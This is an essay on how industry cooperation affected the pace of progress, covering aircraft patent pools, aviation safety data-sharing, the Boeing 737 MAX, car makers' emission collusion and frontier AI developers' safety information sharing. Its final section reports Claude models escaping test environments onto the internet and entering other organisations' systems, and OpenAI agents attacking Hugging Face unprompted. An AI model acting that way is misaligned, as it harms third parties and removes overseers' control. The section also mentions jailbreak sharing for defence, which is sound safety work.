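Bittlingmayer thinks it was not. The members competed fiercely to sell aircraft. Douglas had built none of the U.S. airlines' passenger fleet in 1932, 93 percent of it in 1944 and 27 percent in 1965. Cruising speeds rose from under 200 miles an hour in the 1930s to over 500 in the 1960s. The largest airliners of the 1930s carried 30 passengers, while the typical airliner on main domestic routes in the 1960s carried over 100. These figures make a conspiracy against progress seem unlikely, but they don't show that progress was as fast as it could have been. The armed forces were also paying for much of it, and in 1967 military orders made up 56 percent of the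 industry's work.

Bittlingmayer's other main evidence is that the pool took in only 121 of the 1,548 new American aerospace patents between 1968 and 1972, or 8 percent, so it did not control invention in the field. But this could also support the government's case. If companies that built most of the country's aircraft produced so few of its aerospace patents, they may have had too little reason to invent. They may just as well have kept inventing without bothering to patent ideas they would have to give away, and patent counts can't distinguish between the two.

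Patent pools have done more harm in other industries. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* examines 20 American industries during the New Deal and finds that patenting fell by 16 percent after companies formed a pool. The fall came mainly in fields where competitors had combined patents on rival ways of doing the same thing. An aircraft combines many different inventions, so an aircraft pool should do less harm. I think the aircraft pool saved its members a good deal in legal fees and probably didn't speed up or slow down the field much.

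### The engine cowling

Research at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics had a clearer effect on pace. Congress created the committee in 1915 to study the problems of flight and find practical solutions. In May 1926 its Langley laboratory in Virginia held its first conference for aircraft manufacturers, and 46 people came. One of them asked how far a metal cover, or cowling, could extend over an air-cooled engine before the engine overheated. Designers left the cylinders of these engines exposed to the wind to keep them cool, which caused a lot of drag.

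Fred Weick, an engineer at the laboratory, planned tests of ten engine arrangements, from a bare engine to a completely enclosed one. The armed forces and interested manufacturers approved the plan. Weick's team used a new wind tunnel, then the largest in the world, that could hold a full-sized propeller. The enclosed engine overheated at first, so the team reshaped the air openings and added guides that directed air over the hottest parts. The engine then stayed about as cool as a bare one, and the full cowling reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional design.

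The committee published these results immediately, in November 1928. The cowling raised the speed of a Curtiss Hawk from 118 to 137 miles an hour, and the committee estimated that a manufacturer could fit one for about $25. In February 1929, a Lockheed aircraft with the cowling set a nonstop record from Los Angeles to New York, and a Lockheed engineer telegraphed that the record would have been impossible without it.

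Hansen, in *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, warns that publicists gave the committee too much credit. Cruder cowlings already existed, a British laboratory developed a rival design at the same time, and engineers had to fit each cowling to a particular aircraft. When Langley put cowlings on a three-engined Fokker, the two engines under the wings showed no improvement. Weick's team tried 21 engine positions and found that an engine should sit in line with the wing, with its propeller well in front. This time the committee told the American armed forces and manufacturers in confidence before publishing, which helped give them a lead of several months over European companies.

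The research saved each manufacturer from building its own giant wind tunnel, and the manufacturers used the results to compete harder. Martin fitted the cowling to its B-10 bomber and raised its top speed from 195 to 225 miles an hour. Boeing's rival B-9 used the British design and lost the army contract, and Hansen thinks the cowling may have been the reason. Nearly all American airliners and bombers adopted the new engine position after 1932. Shared research very probably sped up the field here, although companies might eventually have made the same improvements alone, and nobody has estimated how much longer that would have taken.

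### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Airlines began to share safety work in earnest after two crashes within ten weeks killed 340 people in 1996. In February 1997, a White House commission told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years. That autumn, government and industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to meet that goal. The airline pilots' union (ALPA) explained in *Safer Skies* that this meant reducing fatal accidents from an average of 5.3 a year to fewer than two by 2007, even though airlines would be flying more.

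The team first listed every accident from 1987 to 1996 that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), a nonprofit, the team assigned each accident to a single type and used the list as the starting point for measuring risk. It then developed remedies, which it calls safety enhancements, and its members had adopted more than 100 of them by 2018.

Airlines adopt these remedies voluntarily, but FAA inspectors check that each airline has considered the risks the team has identified, and they may inspect an airline more closely if it has not. This gives some protection against airlines ignoring the team to save money. The drug and chip consortia had no close equivalent.

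### Where the 83 percent comes from

The best-known claim for this work comes from the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), which says that the fatality risk of American commercial flying fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. ASIAS, the data programme that grew out of the team, instead describes the figure as a fall in the fatal accident rate and says that the team reported it in autumn 2007.

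These are different measures. The fatal accident rate counts every accident in which someone on board dies, so a passenger killed by turbulence counts as much as the loss of a full airliner. Fatality risk weights each accident by the share of people on board who died. If half of them die, the accident counts as half an aircraft. The total, divided by the number of flights, is a passenger's chance of dying on a flight chosen at random. Slides from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, identify this as the team's own measure and apply it to American airline accidents from 1987 to 2000:

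| Type of accident | Fatal accidents | Equivalent number of full aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Crew flies a working aircraft into the ground | 9 | 8.5 |
| Loss of control in flight | 31 | 26.4 |
| All other types | 22 | 9.0 |
| Total | 62 | 43.9 |

Airlines made about 118 million flights in those years, so the risk was 0.37 per million flights, or about one in 2.7 million. An 83 percent drop would bring it to about one in 16 million.

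When the risk is this low, the measured drop depends heavily on which years are included. In a year with 10 million flights, one crash that killed everyone on board would put the risk 73 percent below the old level, while a year without a death would put it 100 percent below. The 83 percent figure is therefore presumably an average over several years. Ending the period in 2008 also made the drop look larger. No passenger died in an American airline crash in 2007 or 2008, but in February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo and killed all 49 people on board.

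Risk also seems to have fallen before the team could have done much to reduce it. ALPA lists four fatal accidents on US airlines between October 1997 and September 1999, compared with the ten or eleven expected from the old average. Only one of the four killed more than one person. The team had only just started work, so part of the improvement must have come from luck or from changes already under way. The luck ended in January 2000, when a single crash killed 88 people.

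New equipment and regulation account for some of the rest. Terrain warning systems, which the FAA made airlines install by 2005, alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground. They have almost eliminated the first type of crash in the table among American passenger airlines. But that type made up only 19 percent of the risk, so even eliminating it completely would explain less than a quarter of the 83 percent fall. Loss of control made up 60 percent. If the table is a fair guide to the years before the team began, at least half of the fall must have come from fewer or less deadly loss-of-control accidents. Better training and newer aircraft could both have helped with those.

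The FAA gives credit to new aircraft, regulations and "other activities" alongside the team. MITRE, the nonprofit research organisation that analyses the industry's shared data, is less careful in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, which credits the team with the whole reduction. Separating the team's effect from the rest would require comparing American airlines with airlines elsewhere that bought similar aircraft but had no such team. I would guess that the team made a real difference, because it chose its remedies based on what had killed people, but its effect was at most the full 83 percent reduction and probably less.

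The figure also doesn't show whether pooling flight data helped, because the airlines started pooling it in October 2007, after nearly all of the improvement had happened.

### From a pilot's report to a new procedure

By 2007 there were too few crashes left to learn from, so the FAA and the airlines decided to look for problems in ordinary flights. Their programme is called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, or ASIAS, and some people would like AI developers to copy it. It works in five steps:

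1. A pilot reports a mistake or a hazard to the airline, or the airline downloads the data that its aircraft record on every flight.
2. The airline sends these records to MITRE without the details that would identify people, such as names in pilots' reports.
3. MITRE's analysts combine them with radar tracks, weather data and other sources to reconstruct what happened. They search for patterns with software, and also follow up concerns that people raise at InfoShare, a closed meeting that about 800 safety specialists attend twice a year.
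4. A working group from government and industry makes a first assessment. If the problem looks serious, experts study it in depth and give their findings to the Safety Team, which designs a remedy.
5. Airlines adopt the remedy, and MITRE tracks whether the problem becomes less common.

One of the first problems concerned terrain warning systems. Pilots reported that the alarm sometimes went off when they were in no danger, and some were starting to take it less seriously. This danger would not have shown up in a count of crashes. No airline could easily tell whether its own crews, the equipment or the airport was at fault. MITRE compared alarms across airlines and identified what was setting them off. The Safety Team then adopted remedies in 2009, and pilots reported fewer false alarms, but nobody can say how many crashes this prevented, if any.

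Pooling data helps most with rare events. Suppose a dangerous fault appears once in every 100,000 flights. A very busy business-jet operator, making 1,000 flights a year, would see it about once a century. Airlines that together make 10 million flights a year would see it about 100 times a year, often enough to notice if most cases happened at the same airport. In 2014 the Safety Team adopted its first remedies based entirely on pooled data, with no earlier accident or incident to prompt them.

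Some of this knowledge also helps aircraft fly more efficiently. When the FAA redesigned routes around several large cities, partly to allow more efficient descents, ASIAS analysts showed the designers where collision and terrain alarms were already common. Better safety information can make it easier to change routes to improve performance, much as it could let a drug company test a riskier compound.

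### What the airlines wanted in return

Airlines would not hand over records of their own mistakes without protection. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, members may use the data only for safety, not for commercial, competitive, punitive or legal purposes. MITRE stores the data and signs the agreements with members. Because the FAA doesn't have the data, nobody can get it from the agency through a freedom of information request, and FAA staff cannot see which airline a record came from.

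Members also cannot use the programme to rank each other, because a safety manager can compare an airline only with the anonymous average. Paul Morell, the head of safety at US Airways, told the Flight Safety Foundation that this comparison shows whether a problem at one airport is specific to the airline or shared by everyone who flies there. Taking part is much less risky because no airline can use the shared data to advertise itself as safer than a rival.

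Pilots have similar protection when they report an honest mistake, although the FAA still punishes reckless behaviour and flagrant violations. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it. They explained that they could see only the taxiway lights, because water had flooded an electrical box and put out the runway lights. If they had feared punishment, they might have kept quiet, and the next crew could have made the same mistake.

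Membership grew quickly on these terms. ASIAS says that seven airlines signed up in 2007, while MITRE says four. By 2022, the 46 participating airlines operated over 99 percent of U.S. airline flights. Total membership has since passed 220 operators, but most of the others fly business jets, small private aircraft or helicopters. In 2015, organisers told the Flight Safety Foundation that no member had ever left because someone misused its data.

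The protections limit how accident investigators and FAA inspectors can use the pooled data. Under a 2012 agreement, investigators can ask for the data, but nobody may use it to judge an individual airline. If an airliner runs off a runway because its crew were slow to brake, investigators cannot publish a comparison between that crew and the industry norm. A government audit, reported by HSToday, found that inspectors had no access to national trends that could have helped them supervise airlines. The audit also found that the FAA did not expect ASIAS to be fully able to predict risks until 2025, 18 years after it began.

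I think the bargain is still sensible, because few reports would be filed without protection and inspectors have other ways to find a careless airline. But it is much better suited to problems that many airlines share than to one company's bad decisions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines share data about how crews fly finished aircraft, but the fiercest rivalry in aviation is between the companies that design the aircraft. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with engines that burned less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but in 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus jets. Within weeks Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because this would be quicker than developing a new aircraft.

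The 737 MAX's new engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software that pushed the nose down automatically, and let it act on a single sensor's reading. Boeing wanted to tell airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and it left the software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings set off the software on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The crews lost control and 346 people died. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule.

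The 737 MAX is about as clear a case of racing and corner-cutting as aviation offers, and airline data-sharing was poorly suited to preventing it. ASIAS did not study the risk of a similar failure on the aircraft until 2019, after the first crash. Both crashes happened to foreign airlines, outside the American programme. One useful warning came the day before the Indonesian crash, when a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and managed to land it. If pilots everywhere had received a full account of that flight at once, it might have helped the Ethiopian crew five months later. But such sharing would still have come after Boeing had designed, certified and sold the aircraft.

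Five manufacturers belonged to ASIAS by 2018, but membership did not require Boeing to show its designs to Airbus. The FAA was responsible for checking new designs and had delegated much of this work to Boeing's own employees. The FAA's *Performance and Accountability Report* for 2021 lists better oversight of aircraft certification among the agency's main challenges. The Safety Team's measure of risk does not include the 346 deaths because it covers only American airlines.

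### The collision near Washington

Sharing can also fail when the right data are available. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died, more than in any American airline accident since 2001.

The helicopter was on an approved route that crossed below the path of jets approaching one of the runways. In March 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported that a helicopter and a jet could come within 75 feet of each other vertically there even if both pilots followed the rules. The board also found, from existing records of flights near the airport, that helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December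 2024, or about 13 times a day. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Pilots' voluntary reports and FAA data going back to 2011 showed that helicopters had set off collision alarms in airliner cockpits at least once a month.

ASIAS exists to combine records like these, but the FAA closed the route near the airport only after the collision. Auditors had noticed a similar weakness much earlier. Claims Journal (2012) reports that air traffic controllers were filing plenty of reports under their own no-punishment programme, but that the FAA was not using them effectively to improve safety. The controllers' union disagreed and said the programme had already identified problems.

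At Denver, airlines and the FAA did act on such warnings. Aircraft approaching two parallel runways kept setting off each other's collision alarms, and ASIAS analysts helped a team from the FAA and the industry assess the danger. In 2022, after ten years of work, the FAA introduced a new approach to one of the runways, at a three-degree angle, to keep the aircraft further apart.

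## Car makers' agreements that slowed pollution controls

In two cases about vehicle exhaust, authorities accused car makers of ending a race to reduce pollution by agreeing not to outdo each other. The American government claimed in 1969 that the country's car makers had agreed to delay pollution controls, but the companies denied it. In 2021, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen admitted to the European Commission that they had colluded over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. Both cases grew out of joint technical work that officials otherwise welcomed. Airlines also cooperate, by warning each other of dangers, but each remains free to be safer than the rest.

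### Detroit's joint research on smog

Exhaust fumes caused about 60 percent of American air pollution in the late 1960s, according to Time's *Autos*, and the federal government encouraged car makers to work together to reduce them. The companies had begun joint smog research in the 1950s through their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. In July 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution devices royalty-free.

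Much of the joint work was ordinary precompetitive research. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), a later version of the settlement that ended the case, lists the reports the companies exchanged in the two years before October 1969. One panel received 80 papers on engine changes, and another received 67 on measuring emissions. Nissan contributed a study of how humidity affects readings of nitrogen oxides, and Toyota one on catalytic converters.

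Some papers concerned future products. On 17 December 1968, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors each presented its proposed emission controls for 1970 models. A company that knows which controls its main rivals will use on their next cars has little reason to fear that one of them will surprise it with a cleaner car.

Less than four weeks later, the Justice Department sued the four companies and their association. It alleged a conspiracy that had lasted since 1953, according to Pop History Dig. The clearest example was the "blow-by" device, which General Motors had developed to feed unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. It cost the customer $5 to $10. The companies fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models on, but the government said they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait.

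The government also alleged that car executives had lied when they said that fitting exhaust controls to all 1966 models was technologically impossible. The companies did fit the controls that year, but the government said they did so only because outside firms had developed similar devices. Two such firms were W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry. The car makers rejected both firms' systems and used two of their own.

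### How free sharing removes the reward for moving first

A driver breathes very little of their own exhaust, so few customers will pay much for a cleaner car. A company that develops a pollution device can still hope to earn royalties from rivals, win some customers who care about pollution, or be ready first when a regulator requires the device. Free licensing removes the royalties and lets rivals catch up sooner, and agreeing to install the device on the same date removes any remaining lead.

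Suppose a device costs $8 million to develop. The first company to fit it expects $5 million in royalties and $6 million from selling cleaner cars for a year before its rivals catch up. It would make $3 million, so it goes ahead. If it has to license the device for free, it loses $2 million, even if it keeps its one-year lead. If it also has to wait until everyone is ready, it loses the full $8 million. Its rivals face the same figures, so under either restriction nobody develops the device.

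Sharing looks much better once the law requires a device. Four companies working separately would spend $32 million to meet the rule, while a joint programme would cost them $8 million, or $2 million each. Free sharing is therefore a cheap way to meet a standard, but it gives companies little reason to find out whether they could meet a stricter one. They may prefer not to know, because a regulator could decide to require a device once it is shown to work.

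Instant publication slows the AI laboratories in Gan's model for the same reason, a loss of reward. The slowdown reduces danger when laboratories are racing towards something dangerous, but it prolongs harm when companies are racing towards a remedy.

Outside inventors could put some pressure on the companies, since a firm that makes no cars has nothing to lose from stricter rules. But the government alleged that the car makers used their patent agreement to limit what they would pay outsiders. It later made a similar allegation about the aircraft makers' patent pool.

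### A settlement without a verdict

The car makers denied the charges. Chrysler said they would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want. That worry was reasonable, since officials had encouraged the cooperation and a company could not easily tell which parts they would later attack.

No court decided whether the car makers were liable. According to the district court's 1969 opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, a grand jury investigated for 18 months and ended without an indictment. The government and the companies then negotiated for eight months and agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Several states, counties and cities wanted the companies to admit liability, which would have helped their own claims for damages. The companies refused, and the court approved the decree in October 1969 without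 an admission.

Private lawsuits did not settle whether the car makers had delayed pollution controls, either. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, a group of such cases from the early 1970s, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. They also did not claim that the car makers had conspired to stop outside firms from making pollution-control devices.

Even if the blow-by device came a year late, the agreement may not have caused the delay. Few customers wanted the device, so it would probably have spread slowly anyway, and each company might have waited on its own. The royalty-free licence also helped by letting every company use General Motors' device once it decided to fit it. The American case is better evidence of how such an agreement could work than of how much pollution this one caused.

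### The German car makers and their AdBlue tanks

The evidence is stronger in the European case, because the companies kept notes of their meetings and admitted taking part. The case concerned selective catalytic reduction, which can remove about 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust by spraying in a urea solution called AdBlue. The car carries the AdBlue in a separate tank. If drivers refill the tank after a fixed distance, a smaller tank means less AdBlue per kilometre and dirtier exhaust.

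Engineers from Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche met regularly as the "circle of five". Portolano's *For the first time, the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, a law firm's summary of the decision, describes an agreement of 25 June 2009 to use AdBlue tanks of 8 to 10 litres, enough for about 10,000 kilometres. In 2011 the companies agreed on still smaller tanks. They also told each other how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use.

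According to the Commission's press release, reproduced in EACCNY's *Antitrust*, the companies had the technology to clean emissions better than the law required but avoided competing on it for over five years. *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding on car emission* (Euronews, 2021) reports that the Commission fined Volkswagen, which owns Audi and Porsche, €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission cut all the fines by 20 percent because it had never before treated a restriction on technical development alone as a cartel.

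The companies argued that they had organised the meetings to avoid competition problems and that the topics had no bearing on competition. The Commission replied that car makers advertise their environmental performance and that internal documents showed the companies thought customers cared about refills. Its original charges were broader. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* says they covered conduct starting in 2006 and included particle filters for petrol cars. The Commission later dropped the charge about filters for lack of evidence.

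The Commission did not have to prove that the agreement made any car dirtier, because it considered such an agreement harmful by its nature. This matters for BMW's defence in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, where the company says it always built tanks well above the agreed sizes, fitted two tanks to most vehicles, and used a second cleaning system alongside AdBlue. BMW also says the Commission recognised the larger tanks in its decision.

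### Did the agreement make diesel cars dirtier?

Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect on cars and pollution in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*. They used data on European car sales from 2007 to 2018, AdBlue tank sizes and on-road emissions. The European limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars fell from 0.18 to 0.08 grams per kilometre with the Euro 6 standard, which applied to new models from September 2014. Cars in the road tests emitted three times the new limit on average, and nearly three-quarters of the tested models exceeded it.

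These results conflict with the idea that the companies merely agreed not to do better than the law required. The Commission did not examine whether their cars met the standard, and found no sign that they had coordinated the illegal software some car makers used to cheat in tests. But the 2009 plan allowed at most one litre of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres, while in an engineering study that Alé-Chilet and colleagues cite, meeting Euro 6 in real driving took 2 to 2.5 litres.

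Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the average tank, at 16 litres, was about 13 litres too small. At their estimate of €42 per litre, a large enough tank would have cost the manufacturer about €550 more per car. Buyers would also have paid €231 to keep the boot space it would have taken up. A company therefore had good reason to fit a tank that was too small even without an agreement, as long as it did not expect to be caught.

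The agreement made breaking the rules less risky. When several large companies break a rule together, they share the blame and have no reason to report each other, whereas law-abiding rivals would have a reason to report a company that broke it alone. The companies may also expect their government to hesitate before punishing a major industry. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that acting together lowered the companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million, depending on what they would have done separately.

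The estimates are weakest on that last question. The whole industry might have met the standard if the German companies had not colluded, or most companies might have broken it anyway, with the agreement only making the German cars somewhat worse. The second scenario seems to fit the data better, because companies outside the agreement also sold cars with tanks that were too small. The German companies' cars used only about 8 percent less AdBlue relative to fuel than the others.

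Across these scenarios, the harm from extra pollution exceeded the gains to companies and buyers by €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion. Alé-Chilet and colleagues consider the fine large enough to make up for this difference, but they use the pre-discount figure of €2.7 billion. The final fines were little more than half the lowest estimate of the difference.

### Where the authorities drew the line

Neither authority objected to joint research as such. In a letter accompanying the European Commission's decision in *Case AT.40178* (2021), the Commission's competition department listed eight kinds of cooperation on AdBlue systems that it saw no reason to act against. The American settlement, as the court modified it in 1982, also allowed joint research and development. The table compares what the authorities accepted with what they prohibited or penalised.

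| Subject | Accepted | Prohibited or penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Joint research, with each company choosing when to install the results (US) | Agreements to delay devices or restrict each company's choice of date (US) |
| Performance | Minimum quality for parts, which any company may exceed (EU) | Agreed tank sizes and refill distances that limit cleaning (EU) |
| Information | Anonymous, combined forecasts of demand for AdBlue (EU) | Exchanges of each company's tank plans and expected AdBlue use (EU) |
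| Regulators | Joint statements (US) and a common position on future laws (EU) | Agreements not to make separate statements (US) |

American officials seem to have worried more about car makers agreeing on dates for pollution devices than about them sharing technology. The original settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential emission technology as well as from agreeing on dates, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The 1982 version dropped the ban on sharing technology but kept the ban on agreed dates. An agreed date for a pollution device is a pacing agreement, like the one that plaintiffs now allege among AI developers, except that the car makers allegedly delayed pollution controls rather than the product itself.

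The Commission distinguished agreements that set a minimum level of performance from those that set a maximum. The German companies could agree on a standard filler neck, so that any AdBlue bottle would fit any car, and develop dosing software together, because each company still set the dose for its own models. The chip makers' target for cutting greenhouse gases was also a minimum, since any company could cut more.

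Companies can also remove the reward for doing better by withholding information from customers. In Britain, ten car makers and two trade bodies paid £77.7 million in fines, partly because the car makers had agreed not to compete in advertising how recyclable their cars were, according to the competition regulator's announcement (CMA, *Car industry settles competition law case*). A company could still build a more recyclable car, but it would gain few customers by doing so.

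The American remedy addressed secrecy by giving outsiders access to what the companies had shared with each other. Each manufacturer had to license its older shared patents free to anyone who asked, and the association had to give the listed technical reports to the Environmental Protection Agency. Under the 1982 version, car makers also had to send the Justice Department a copy of any new agreement to restrict publicity about their research on pollution devices.

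Car makers' cooperation could slow pollution controls even when regulators were involved. American officials had encouraged the joint research, and the German companies were working under a published emission limit. A regulator often learns what is possible by watching the best company, which it cannot do if the companies agree to perform alike or to communicate with it only as a group. European regulators relied especially on such comparisons because they tested diesel cars only in a laboratory and could not see how much AdBlue each engine needed on the road. A small AdBlue tank would not look suspicious to them if every large company fitted one. After the Volkswagen scandal and the introduction of a more demanding test, road emissions from the German companies' cars fell from 2.8 times the limit to about 1.5 times.

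## What frontier AI developers share about safety

American and European authorities accepted joint research by car makers but objected to agreements on dates and limits. So far, the formal agreements among frontier AI developers cover sharing information but not dates. Six developers warn each other about attacks on their models and dangerous abilities the models have gained. In September 2026, several of their leaders also called for a slower pace, but they have not published an agreement to slow down.

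### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's staff spent about a year working out legal terms with the members' experts and lawyers, and in March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

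- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. The best-known example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. Members can share who is attacking and how.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting without human control.

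If OpenAI finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it can send the prompt to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum through the Forum's private channel. Specialists at each company can then try it on their own models and use it to improve their filters, tests or safety training. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all for safety or security. But sharing is voluntary, so OpenAI could also fix its own model without telling anyone.

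By February 2026, members had shared details of security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts about biology and computer security that could have harmless or dangerous purposes. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

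Neither document gives the number of reports or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another warned it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a jailbreak helps attackers. A count of reports would not help them, and it would show outsiders how often members use the channel.

The Forum has no Chinese members, and neither is SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a member. This limits how well the agreement protects the public, since someone blocked by all six members can try another company's model. The Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier developers, but in May 2026 it was still describing a pilot among its own members.

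### What members keep to themselves

The agreement does not call for members to reveal how they train their models, how much computing power their next model will need, or when they will release it. Companies have commercial reasons to keep these things private, and an agreement on release dates would be a pacing agreement.

Failed safety techniques are a more serious omission. If attackers can get around a filter, the flaw counts as a vulnerability and a member can report it. But if a company spends six months on a way of training models to be honest and it doesn't work, the result fits none of the three categories, and other companies may repeat the work. Drug companies became about twice as likely to drop a project after a close rival's drug failed, and they could react because the failures were public. AI developers have no regular way to learn about each other's failures.

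Reports on capabilities of concern could reveal the most about the race. If Anthropic tells the other members that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, they learn roughly how advanced the model is. The rules stop them from using the report to build a better product, but their managers will still remember it when they decide how fast to move. Rivals learn much more from a report made months before a model's release than from one made on the day, because developers often publish the results of such tests at release. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how advanced rivals are can make a close race more dangerous, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it helps rivals keep to a slower pace.

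### Tests of rivals' models, published research and copying

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in the summer of 2025, with some safeguards switched off, and both published their findings. Anthropic judged that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped too readily with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which avoided errors but made the models less useful.

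These tests mainly served the public, because a rival has good reason to look hard for faults and anyone could read the results. The companies revealed few secrets, since their rivals could already use the models like any other customer. But because the models were already available, the tests came too late to stop a bad release.

Companies also publish much of their safety research, which outsiders can use as freely as Forum members can. In the second of two essays on pacing, Amodei describes this as part of a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt each other's safety methods and try to match each other's good practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. Publishing therefore helps Anthropic hire people as well as making other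 companies' models safer. The main weakness of this kind of sharing is that each company chooses what to publish.

Some companies have also disclosed accidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have reported similar incidents. Such reports embarrass the company that makes them, and other developers can use them to check their own test environments.

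An April 2026 exchange about Chinese competitors copying American models served the companies' interests more directly. A developer can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that unauthorised distillation on an industrial scale transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He warned that foreign governments could use the copies for cyberattacks, and that criminals could use them too if the copiers released them openly.

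Those dangers are real, but American developers would presumably want to stop the copying even if every copy kept its safeguards, because cheap copies take their customers and shrink their lead. The exchange therefore protects the members' lead at least as much as it protects the public. SEMATECH similarly protected its members' lead with an early rule that kept new equipment from non-members for a year.

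### Amodei's first essay

In the essay of 12 September that prompted other leaders to endorse a slower pace, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. The second is an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

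*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that as recently as January, Amodei argued that slowing down was practically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. He now supports slowing down, partly because he thinks extra time has become more useful. In 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a powerful system might deceive people or escape control. With current models, he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

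The essay proposes three steps. In the first, companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on standards and speed, with government support where the law makes this difficult. The third is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

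Evaluators working inside each company would make a slowdown more credible, because they could find out whether any company was secretly training larger models. A company will not slow down for long if it suspects its rivals of doing so. Sharing jailbreaks doesn't provide this reassurance, because a company can report every flaw it finds and still be racing.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed slowing down, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of development would benefit the leader if it stopped others from catching up. This is a good reason not to let the leading company set the limit, though it doesn't make the danger any less real.

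### The planned standards body

Three days after the essay appeared, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, so their talks began before Amodei's public appeal. Lehane described the talks as being about safety, not speed. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he cited airlines as a precedent and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the company would slow down.

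A day later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies wanted to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted to set it up with the government. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an order for a joint body, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

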